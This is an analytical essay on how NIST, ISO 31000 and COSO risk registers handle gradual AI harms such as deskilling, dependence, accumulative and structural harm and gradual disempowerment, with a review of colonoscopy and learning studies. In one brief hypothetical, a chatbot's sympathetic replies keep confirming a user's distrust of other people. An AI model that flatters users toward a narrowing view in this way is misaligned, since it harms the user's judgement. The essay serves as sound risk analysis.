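# Why event-based risk registers miss gradual and structural AI harms

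## What a risk register records, and what gradual harm is

A risk register is a table of the risks an organisation has identified. Each risk has a row, with columns for its estimated likelihood and damage, the organisation's planned response, and who is responsible for it. Companies, hospitals, charities and government departments keep registers, and some governments keep one for the whole country. Most rows describe something that could happen on a particular day, such as a fire, a fraud or a computer break-in. A triggering event is an occurrence with a specific date that turns a recorded risk into actual harm.

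Some harms that researchers attribute to artificial intelligence (AI) do not happen on a particular day. A profession may lose skills it no longer practises. An institution may come to depend on a system it cannot replace, and people may lose influence over economies and governments as machines take over the work. Whether a register can represent these harms depends on what its columns require.

### The fields of the template

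The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards and guidance, publishes a risk register template and explains each column. The template appears in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025; NIST IR 8286 Rev. 1). Enterprise risk management means handling all of an organisation's risks together instead of department by department. The template covers cybersecurity, but *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, a companion report by Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025), notes that a similar one could be used for any type of risk.

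The description is the most important field. NIST's example of a bad entry is "I'm worried about floods", because nobody can analyse it. A good description runs from cause to effect: a hurricane causes a storm surge, the surge floods the data centre, the file servers fail and the business loses revenue. In another NIST scenario, construction workers cut a fibre-optic cable that had no protective conduit, so the data centre loses its connection and the company's financial systems go down. The table below turns that scenario into a full entry. The scores, costs and job title are invented.

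| Field | What it holds | Entry for the cable |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Rank among the other entries | 3 |
| Description | The scenario, as cause and effect | Construction work cuts an unprotected cable; financial systems become unavailable |
| Category | A theme that groups similar entries | Physical and environmental protection |
| Likelihood | Probability of the scenario before any further response | 0.10 in the coming year |
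| Impact | Consequences if it occurs | $800,000 |
| Exposure | Likelihood and impact combined | $80,000 |
| Response type | Accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid | Mitigate |
| Response cost | Estimated cost of the response | $60,000 |
| Response description | What people will actually do | Lay the cable in conduit |
| Owner | The party accountable for the risk | Head of network operations |
| Status | Current condition of the risk | Open |

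Exposure is the score that lets one row compete with another. The NIST formula multiplies the total loss if the risk occurs by the probability that it will:

exposure = likelihood × impact = 0.10 × $800,000 = $80,000

The result is an average over many hypothetical years. In any single year, the company loses either nothing or about $800,000. If the conduit cuts the likelihood to 0.02, the remaining exposure, called the residual risk, falls to $16,000. The work costs $60,000 and reduces the exposure by $64,000, so on average it slightly more than pays for itself in the first year.

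Likelihood can be the product of two probabilities. In the companion report, Quinn and colleagues take a health database of about 12,000 records and suppose a 70% chance that a known group of attackers targets it and a 30% chance that such an attack succeeds, which gives a likelihood of 21%. A successful attack would cost $1.3 million if it destroyed the data and $2.5 million if it disclosed them, so the exposure is between $273,000 and $525,000. Organisations without figures this good often rate both likelihood and impact as "low", "moderate" or "high" and read the exposure off a grid.

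### Where the events come in

The register is the working document of a six-step cycle: identify the context, identify the risks, analyse them, prioritise them, plan and carry out responses, then monitor and adjust. The second to fifth steps all treat a risk as an event. Quinn and colleagues explain the second as "determining which events could enhance or impede objectives". In the third, staff estimate "the likelihood that each identified risk event will occur", and the fourth uses those estimates to calculate exposure and rank the risks. In the fifth, an organisation may hold a reserve of money or labour for a risk and release it once "the time for the risk to occur has passed". This makes sense for the cable, because the money can go elsewhere once the builders next door finish and leave.

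The other two steps are worded more loosely. Context means the organisation's whole operating environment, and monitoring means checking that "risk conditions" stay within the limits leaders have set. Organisations can monitor a key risk indicator, a quantity measured for warning that a risk is nearing such a limit. NIST's example is an increase in outsiders scanning a network, which may precede an attack. The cable's owner might count permits for digging along its route.

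The sample register for a whole enterprise also includes gradual processes among its ten rows. One row reads "Retiring staff lead to personnel shortages", with an owner in the human resources department and a medium exposure. Another, ranked ninth, reads "Failure to innovate results in market share erosion". Neither happens on a particular date. The companion report also advises that a moderate event recurring every week may add up to more than a rare major one, and suggests recording the expected loss per year alongside the loss per occurrence. Both reports define risk generally as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", which does not mention an event. So the format can record a slow process, provided that somebody notices it, phrases it as a scenario and gives it a score.

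Another limit is that the register model, as Quinn and colleagues write, "illustrates a single point in time". They expect users to repeat the cycle, and they suggest a separate risk detail record for history and schedules. One reading a year may be enough for a cable. A slow decline is harder to judge, because a single measurement of how well staff can do a task does not show whether they are getting better or worse. Modellers of slow processes therefore distinguish stocks from flows. A stock is a quantity that persists, such as the skill of a workforce. A flow is the rate at which something increases or reduces the stock, as practice builds skill and disuse erodes it. The template has a column for the current assessment but none for its rate of change.

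### Why organisations value the format

Because money and attention are limited, managers use exposure to decide which risks to spend on first. In the NIST sample, the theft of a computer from the reception area has a likelihood of 0.75 and an impact of 0.1, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Its exposure is 7.5%, and the organisation accepts the risk and spends nothing on it. A ransomware attack on the financial systems scores 0.9 for both likelihood and impact, and the organisation budgets $3.7 million against it. Organisations may also leave risks out of the register if their exposure is below a set minimum.

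Ownership matters as much as ranking, because each row names somebody who must choose a response and answer for it, which makes it harder for a known problem to belong to nobody. Senior managers can merge departments' registers and draw a list of the top ten risks from the result. Auditors can use the register to check whether the promised responses took place. US federal agencies must prepare a full risk profile, a prioritised selection of their most significant risks, at least once a year, and listed companies use the same kind of information in their disclosures to regulators. A harm that never reaches the register has no rank, owner or budget, and auditors have nothing to check.

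### Deskilling and dependence

Deskilling is the loss of a person's or a workforce's ability to do a task unaided, or the failure to acquire it. For example, a driver who has followed spoken directions for years may be unable to find the way across a familiar city without them. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, describe deskilling as a gradual process and a spectrum, in which people partly lose a skill as they practise it less. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, the use of a tool to spare mental effort. An adult who already knows arithmetic can offload sums to a calculator with little or no harm, but a child who always has a calculator may never learn arithmetic.

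*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" more narrowly, to mean the loss of skills a learner once had. The paper explains that this can happen without anyone making a mistake, because each act of delegation may be reasonable, even efficient, while together they erode the skill. It describes the loss as fairly easy to detect, since a person who once passed an assessment will do visibly worse on the next one, but this is true only if somebody repeats the assessment with the AI switched off.

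People depend on an AI system when withdrawing it would cause serious loss because the alternatives have deteriorated. A small clinic that lets an AI system handle its appointments might reach this point after some years, when the receptionist who knew the old procedure has left, the paper diary is gone and patients no longer telephone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes this lasting pattern from overreliance, a failure of judgement in a single instance, such as accepting one wrong answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) describes people who cannot do without AI even where it is unavailable or unsuitable, and adds that they may lose confidence in abilities they still have.

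Deskilling can lead to dependence, but an organisation can have either without the other. If one employee forgets how to do the accounts and three colleagues remember, the firm has some deskilling but little dependence. A firm whose staff remain skilled may still depend on a system because it has closed the old one and lost the data. Dependence also makes events already in the register more harmful. An outage that once disrupted the clinic for an afternoon may now disrupt it for a week, even though the chance of an outage has not changed.

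### Accumulative and structural harm

Accumulative harm comes from the sum or interaction of many small changes, none of them serious alone. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) give the example of a person who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic, plausible and free of prohibited content, but over many sessions the replies may keep confirming the same interpretation until the person finds it hard to consider another. They do not claim that every system behaves this way, and they insist that long use is not in itself harmful. An assessor has to name a specific bad outcome and show that the series of conversations makes it more likely.

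Adding up small failures would not capture the process, because their order and combination matter. A request for personal details is more persuasive once trust has grown, and facts a user shared for separate tasks reveal more when somebody combines them. Li and colleagues trace the neglect of such harm to three difficulties. First, a slow shift in someone's confidence leaves no record comparable to a dangerous answer, which can be copied and inspected. Second, causes are hard to separate, since a lonely user may have been lonely before turning to the chatbot, and turned to it for that reason. Third, measuring the harm requires choosing an outcome, a baseline and a period, which a test of single answers doesn't need.

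Research attention seems to be skewed the same way. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of 18,000 papers from leading technical AI conferences in 2025 and found 10 on threats to cognition and mental health and none on deskilling. A keyword search misses papers that use other words. They also acknowledge that academics elsewhere and the press discuss the subject a good deal, so the gap they found is specific to the technical literature.

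An accumulative process can still end in an event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes disruptions that compound over time and weaken a society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. A register might well list the triggering event, but the event's severity would come from the weakening that preceded it.

Structural harm arises from the way many actors' choices and incentives interact. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats a harm as structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (its fit with what its developers intend) or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. In hiring, for example, applicants use AI to send hundreds of polished letters, so employers use AI to reject most of them unread, so applicants send more. Both sides may end up worse off, but an applicant who goes back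 to writing five careful letters is only at a greater disadvantage.

The idea of structural risk was a reaction to the older practice of sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) quotes Zwetsloot and Dafoe's objection that this split obscures how technologies often "create risk by shaping the environment and incentives". *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that the surrounding rules and rewards in turn affect which AI people build next. The vocabulary is unsettled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts risks from widespread deployment under "systemic risks", a term that in finance means risks to the whole system that don't appear in any single firm's accounts.

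"Accumulative" describes how a harm builds up over time, and "structural" describes why no single party could have prevented it. The driver who forgets the city after relying on directions suffers an accumulative harm that is hardly structural, since switching off the directions twice a week would stop it. A harm can also be structural and sudden, as when trading programs at several banks, each working as designed, react to one another and push a price down within minutes. Many of the harms in dispute are both accumulative and structural. If every law firm hands its routine drafting to AI because its competitors do, junior lawyers across the profession get less practice each year, and a firm that refuses pays more for the same work. In a register, accumulation makes it hard to say what the likelihood column refers to, and structure makes it hard to name an owner whose actions would be enough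 to prevent the harm.

### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment, the largest of the proposed harms, combines both properties. Under this hypothesis, humans lose influence over economies, culture and states step by step as AI replaces their participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of buying coffee. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply it mostly out of self-interest, and customers can pay for it mainly because they also do work that somebody wants. By the paper's figures, consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output, and labour has received around 60% of that output for over a century. If AI did most of the work, money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and there would be less economic incentive to produce what people want.

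Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture and to states, which would need their citizens less if they could live on taxes from AI profits. They add that each loss makes the others harder to resist, because companies with growing economic power can use it to influence policy and public opinion. All of this could happen without an AI system seizing power.

This argument rests on incentives, and its premises can be challenged. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while economies still needed human labour, the mechanism would stall. Redistribution could also maintain incomes, though Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would preserve people's influence. In the milder version of their scenario, people stay wealthy in absolute terms while their share of economic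 decisions shrinks, and rapid growth in output hides the change.

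## Whether risk standards require a triggering event

ISO 31000, the international guideline on risk management, shares the broad definition of risk in NIST's register guidance, "the effect of uncertainty on objectives". Organisations that manage AI risks may also use NIST's separate AI framework or the enterprise risk management framework from COSO, a US body sponsored by five accounting, auditing and finance associations. Unlike ISO 31000, both define risk in terms of events. All three allow an organisation to record a harm that has no triggering event, but some of the wording makes this easier.

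### Events in ISO 31000

*Risk management* (2018), the current edition of the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 31000, does not mention events in its definition of risk. It mentions them in a note, which explains that people usually express risk in terms of its sources, potential events, and the consequences and likelihood of those events.

ISO defines an event as an "occurrence or change of a particular set of circumstances". The definition sets no limit on how long the change may take. Under a note to the definition, an event can also be something expected that does not happen. If a hospital expects each year's trainee radiologists to reach a certain standard without AI, and one year most of them do not, that is an event in ISO's sense, even though nobody could name the day it happened.

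The 2018 edition also moved away from the language of accidents. The 2009 edition had noted that people sometimes call an event an "incident" or "accident", and call an event without consequences a "near miss". ISO deleted both remarks and added that an event can itself be a source of risk. It also rewrote a note that had mentioned only "initial consequences", which could escalate through "knock-on effects". Under the revised wording, any consequence can escalate through "cascading and cumulative effects".

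A slow change is harder to express as a likelihood. ISO defines likelihood as the chance of something happening, which an organisation may express as a probability or as a frequency over a given period. An insurer can count floods per decade, but nobody can usefully count how often a profession loses its skills. Putting a probability on the decline requires a level and a deadline, for example a 40% chance that by the end of 2028 fewer than 80% of clerks will pass a test without AI. The register then contains something that either happens or does not. But the pass rate falls gradually, and the harm begins well before it drops below 80%.

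The word "objectives" may exclude a larger number of gradual harms than the word "event" does. Suppose a law firm's objectives are revenue and client satisfaction. Neither may suffer for years while its junior lawyers learn less drafting. Under ISO's definition, the firm has a risk to record only if it wants lawyers who can draft unaided, or if it recognises that its revenue will eventually depend on them. ISO also describes an effect as a deviation from the expected. Managers who already forecast a decline in skills may therefore treat it as a planning assumption rather than a risk, even though they probably don't know how fast skills will decline.

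### Incidents and trends in COSO

COSO's earlier framework, *Enterprise Risk Management* (2004), used narrower language. It defined an event as "an incident or occurrence" that affects strategy or objectives, and a risk as the possibility that an event will happen and do harm.

COSO's examples of events are broader than its definition. They include floods, fires and earthquakes, but also changing demographics, family structures and social customs. In one illustration, a shoe manufacturer counts the changing age of its customers and new habits of dress at work as events. Two of COSO's suggested categories for sorting events, "employee capability" and "suppliers/dependencies", would fit deskilling and dependence on AI. COSO evidently did not think an event had to be sudden, though someone who read only the definition might well think so.

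COSO also recommended monitoring data that correlate with events. Banks, for example, watch for late loan payments because these often precede default, and early intervention can help. This method treats a slow signal as a warning of an event that may follow. Some declines never lead to a comparable event, and for those the organisation would have to treat the signal itself as the harm.

COSO revised the framework in 2017 and now defines risk as "the possibility that events will occur" and affect strategy and business objectives. The new definition appears in *Enterprise Risk Management* (2018), a guide to environmental and social risks by COSO and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD). COSO dropped "adversely" so that favourable outcomes count too, but it kept "events".

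The guide also reproduces COSO's recommended wording for a risk description, which begins with the possibility of an "occurrence or circumstance". "Circumstance" covers conditions that have no date. One model description is the possibility that a declining customer base will affect sales. The causes are an ageing and shrinking population in Europe and restrictive immigration laws, so the decline is already under way when the company writes the entry, and the uncertainty is about its effect. An entry about AI could similarly describe the possibility that declining unaided skill among claims handlers will lengthen delays whenever the system is down.

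Managers are more likely to leave out a slow harm when they choose the period over which to assess risks. In 2004 COSO advised them to use the same period as their strategy, and observed that many organisations plan for the short to medium term. In its example, an earthquake above 6.0 on the Richter scale is almost certain to affect a company in California eventually, but much less likely to do so within two years. For a slow decline, a two-year limit reduces the assessed impact rather than the likelihood. A workforce that loses 3% of its remaining skill every year has lost about 6% after two years and 26% after ten. COSO did warn managers not to ignore distant risks, but accepted that they would naturally concentrate on nearer ones.

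### The criticism of COSO and the 2017 revision

Unnamed critics cited in teaching material from the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) argued that COSO discussed risks mainly as events, especially sudden ones with major consequences, and gave too little emphasis to slow changes, such as those in company culture or market sentiment. They also objected that the framework started with the organisation's internal environment instead of the outside world, and that it encouraged managers to treat a risk as having a single outcome when many risks have a range.

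This complaint is fair about emphasis but weaker about scope, since slow social changes count as events under the 2004 text. The objections also reinforce one another. A company that looks inward first will probably notice staff fraud sooner than a gradual shift across its whole profession, and a single predicted outcome suits a broken machine better than a decline of uncertain extent.

COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), the summary of the new framework, attributed the revision to the growing complexity of risk and boards' demand for better reporting, and did not present it as a reply to these critics. Several of the changes are still relevant. One of the framework's twenty principles is that organisations should identify and assess changes that may substantially affect their strategy and objectives. COSO also said that enterprise risk management is more than a list of risks, and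 connected it with resilience, meaning the ability to anticipate and respond to change.

COSO's treatment of strategy may matter most for gradual harm. COSO argues that risk managers have typically looked for things that could upset a chosen strategy, whereas the most significant losses of value come from a strategy that does not support the organisation's mission, or from the implications of the strategy itself. Suppose an insurer gives all its routine claims to an AI system, and the system works as promised. After some years, the insurer may have nobody who learned to judge difficult claims by handling easy ones. A manager who asked only what could go wrong with the system would miss this loss, because it results from the strategy's success.

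### The NIST AI framework

NIST's definition of AI risk depends on events more than ISO's or COSO's definitions of risk do. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, defines risk as a combined measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which is close to the exposure formula in the register template. NIST then loosens this to include circumstances, describing the harm that would arise "if the circumstance or event occurs", wording it adapted from a US government circular. In the framework's introduction, NIST also says that AI risks may be long-term or short-term, and systemic or localised.

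NIST's definition is wider than ISO's in one respect, because it counts communities, society and the planet among those that may suffer harm. A harm can therefore qualify even if it doesn't affect the organisation's own objectives, but the organisation still has to decide to look for it.

NIST's advice on measuring risk comes closer to covering gradual harm than its definition of risk does. It warns that a risk may be latent at one time and increase as AI systems adapt and evolve, and it encourages organisations to track risks as they emerge. It also points out that managing an AI system that supports or replaces human work requires a baseline for comparison, which is hard to construct because people and machines do tasks differently.

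Deskilling adds a further difficulty because the human baseline can decline. If a bank compares its AI system every year with its current loan officers, and the officers are getting worse, the system will seem to improve even if it has not changed. The bank would detect the decline only if it had tested its officers before introducing the system, or if it kept some officers working without it.

### Companion guidance and revisions

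Two companion documents extend ISO 31000. ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, applies it to organisations that develop or use AI. ISO 31050 gives guidance on managing emerging risks to improve resilience. Its draft entered a final ballot in May 2023, according to the iTeh Standards catalogue entry *Risk management*. An emerging risk can be sudden, like a new kind of computer attack, and a gradual harm can be familiar, like the decline of mental arithmetic after calculators arrived. Guidance on emerging risks is therefore likely to help more with slow harms that people still find unfamiliar than with those they have got used to.

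ISO and NIST are both revising their main texts, so either could still change the role of events in its definition of risk. Work on a third edition of ISO 31000 began in October 2024, according to *Risk management*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN. The comment period on a committee draft closed on 1 March 2026, according to *Risk management*, the equivalent page from Serbia's ISS. ISO's *Risk management* lists the draft as the replacement for the 2018 edition. The same ISO committee also has a working group on societal risk management. NIST has announced an update to version 1.0 of its AI framework.

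### Templates, scores and habit

The assumption that a risk must involve an event comes mostly from templates, scoring and habit, although the definitions contribute to it. COSO and NIST use the word "event" in the sentence people are most likely to read and copy, and a likelihood column can only be filled in for something that may or may not happen. But none of the texts contains an instruction to leave out slow changes.

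Companies that have noticed a slow risk may still leave it out of their risk disclosures. COSO and WBCSD report in their guide that the issues in companies' sustainability reports do not always match the risks they disclose. One reason WBCSD's member companies gave was that such risks were hard to express in money and therefore hard to rank, particularly when the effects would emerge over an unknown period. They also said that risk managers and sustainability specialists worked together too little, and that some companies regarded these risks as less significant than conventional financial or operational ones. The guide lists "rate of onset" as a possible measure of risk, so a company that follows it could record how quickly a risk sets in, but the NIST register template has no column for this.

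Luttenton, Samp and Stone (2026) also attribute the problem to how organisations apply the guidance. Their COSO-commissioned paper, *From Guidance to Action*, draws on interviews and a survey of risk managers. They write that, under time pressure, many organisations just multiply likelihood by impact and plot the scores on a coloured grid called a heat map, even though COSO's framework allows for a range of possible impacts. But many board decisions depend less on the average loss than on extreme outcomes and how quickly conditions can shift. Executives who do not want to be responsible for a high-scoring risk may also negotiate its rating down until it leaves the worst corner of the grid. And "medium" risks across several projects can add up to a serious one.

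The survey found that 98% of respondents wanted risk management to play a more strategic role, and that only 7% of programmes were fully integrated into strategic decisions. It measures what risk managers believe about their programmes, not how many slow risks they miss, and COSO has an interest in blaming practice instead of its framework. The criticism of scoring follows from the arithmetic, so it does not depend on these figures.

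As a remedy, Luttenton and colleagues recommend scenarios, ranges of outcomes and "triggers", by which they mean readings that prompt managers to reassess a risk, not events that cause the harm. One transport company in their interviews replaced its fixed heat maps with dashboards that display trends, which should make a slow decline easier to see. However, in the weekly routine they propose, managers ask what has changed and look for exceptions, breaks in a trend and breached thresholds. A steady decline is neither an exception nor a break in the trend. If the share of staff who can work unaided falls by one percentage point a quarter, it will look much the same at every board meeting and be 20 points lower after five years. The routine would detect this decline only if somebody had set a threshold before the decline came to seem normal.

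## What has been measured of deskilling and dependence on AI

A company can set a threshold for unaided skill only if it measures how well its staff work without AI. Researchers have started to measure this, mainly among doctors, programmers and students. Their experiments show fairly clearly that people can learn less when AI does their practice for them. The evidence that experienced workers lose skills they already have is much weaker, and there is very little evidence about whether organisations could still manage without their AI systems.

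### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the proportion of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. Some hospitals now use AI systems that mark suspected growths on the video.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the system was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out each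 centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the tool. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years' experience on average.

Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower in the second period (odds ratio 0.69). The rate fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts.

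The 6-point difference is between one autumn and the following winter, so anything else that changed in those months could have contributed to it. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, but the random schedule only decided which of the later examinations used AI. Every doctor worked with AI on some days, so the study has no comparison group of doctors who carried on without it. Chalkidis and Søgaard overestimate the strength of this comparison when they describe the colonoscopies as randomly assigned and conclude that exposure to AI substantially reduced the doctors' abilities.

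### Other explanations for the decline

The centres' workload rose from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that doctors might have found fewer growths simply because they were busier or more tired. Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

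The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test the workload explanation. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, notes that this time can greatly affect the detection rate. Zhou is mainly concerned that the two groups of patients may have differed. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but it was also slightly younger, and younger patients tend to have fewer. The researchers adjusted for sex and age, but they did not know the reason for the examination for more than a third of patients, so they could not fully account for differences between the groups.

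The examinations with AI also make the result harder to interpret. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it in the autumn, a difference that could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may seem more helpful in trials than it is, because exposure to it worsens the unassisted examinations used for comparison. But if the winter patients simply had fewer adenomas, that would also have lowered both the assisted and unassisted rates.

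*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on human judgement and AI, also points out that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced adenomas declined significantly, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about 20%, which is close to the proportional fall in the detection rate, but the sample was slightly too small to rule out chance (p = 0.071). The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed almost the same, at 0.062 and 0.063, so if the doctors were missing more growths, there is no sign that these were the most dangerous ones.

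In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the decline but interpreted it as "skill reallocation". On this view, doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths practise spotting them less and pay more attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. The original study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. In reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as a way of generating hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

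### Later studies in Norway and Japan

Two studies published since then found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) at least 5 mm across.

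Six of the doctors had already performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.76 to 1.12, which excludes a decline as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 but not a smaller one. The result for the less experienced doctors is less certain because three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

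Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the disagreement. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unassisted work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A lapse in attention might disappear once doctors stop using the tool. The measure could also matter, since a Norwegian doctor who began to overlook only very small growths would have kept the same score.

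The Japanese study makes the timing explanation less likely. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) studied a hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so unassisted work could be measured while AI was in use in the other rooms. Detection without AI did not decline over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that, of the 53 doctors in the study, those who already had high detection rates kept improving without AI, while those with low rates stayed about the same. However, the study was not randomised and covered only one hospital, and three years of ordinary practice might have hidden a small loss.

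*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on deskilling in colonoscopy inconsistent. None of the three studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, which would be the most direct test.

### Why a missed growth produces no reportable event

Suppose the Polish decline was a real loss of skill. At the earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients instead of 145. About 39 people would therefore have gone home with growths that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier. Nobody could identify those patients, because in each case the doctor saw nothing and recorded a normal result, and the patient had no reason to complain. Hospital staff can only report a mistake that somebody notices, so on the day of the examination there would be no event to report.

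Some missed adenomas never become cancerous. Others do, but the diagnosis may come years later and at a different hospital. One such cancer reveals little about a doctor's skill, because good doctors also miss adenomas. These cancers are also rare. In a study reported by HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, cancers were found between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in 0.21% of patients before AI came into use and 0.11% afterwards. At the higher rate, a doctor who performs 500 colonoscopies a year would expect about one such cancer among each year's patients, too few to show whether the doctor was getting better or worse. Patients seem to have done better overall in the AI period, although other improvements in care may have contributed.

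A decline in skill would show up much earlier in the detection rate if hospitals kept separate figures for examinations with and without AI, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend. Even this requires a lot of data. With 1,443 examinations, Budzyń and colleagues could only place the decline between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, and they had too few examinations per doctor to judge individuals reliably.

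### Experiments with learners

The colonoscopy studies concern people who had already learned the skill. Experiments with learners provide better evidence about cause and effect because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested AI in mathematics lessons with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The trial covered about fifty classes and four 90-minute sessions (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with a program similar to ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with a version designed to protect learning. Both AI groups did better than the textbook group during practice. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had never had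 it. The protective version largely prevented this loss.

Adults who already know their trade can also learn less when AI helps them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment from the AI developer Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to learn a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before by completing two coding tasks. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. All then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, which is about 15% of the available marks and 0.74 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group was not significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people in the other group did not.

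Scores seem to have depended a good deal on how people used the assistant. Twelve participants relied on it to write or fix their code. They fell into three groups by pattern of use, with average scores between 24% and 39%. Another twelve asked for explanations or worked to understand the code they received, and their groups averaged between 65% and 86%. All these groups were tiny. Participants also chose their own approach, so more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions. In two early pilots, between a quarter and a third of those told not to use AI did so anyway, and Shen and Tamkin moved to a different recruitment platform.

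Even brief use of AI can affect how people work without it afterwards. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments lasting about 15 minutes each. Some participants worked on fraction or reading problems with an AI assistant that had the answers, then lost it without warning for the last three problems. The others worked without AI throughout. Everyone could skip problems, and wrong answers carried no penalty. The table shows the results for the last three problems.

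| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Cohen's d | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The second experiment is the most trustworthy of the three. The first excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could reach that threshold by copying answers. The second used a pretest instead and found an effect less than half as large. The difference in how often AI users and the control group skipped problems was not statistically significant. The loss was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for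 hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group.

Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to subtract fractions, so the AI group had probably missed some practice, and some may have been less willing to try after the AI had given them answers. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they could not tell whether the effect lasts until the next day.

Other experiments found either no harm or a benefit. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, but learning gains did not differ significantly between the two groups given hints. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026)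 describes an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI improved performance while it was available but had no detectable effect on skill afterwards. The experiments suggest that most of the danger comes from receiving finished answers, and that hints and explanations are much safer.

### Studies lasting weeks or years

Few studies have followed learners long enough to see whether these effects accumulate. Liu and colleagues cite one by André Barcaui, who found lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework with AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also summarises a 2026 study by Rani and colleagues that ran for several weeks. Participants' accuracy declined from week to week on new problems they attempted immediately after using AI, and their accuracy before using it did not detectably improve. The study had no comparison group, so the decline might equally reflect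 boredom or harder problems.

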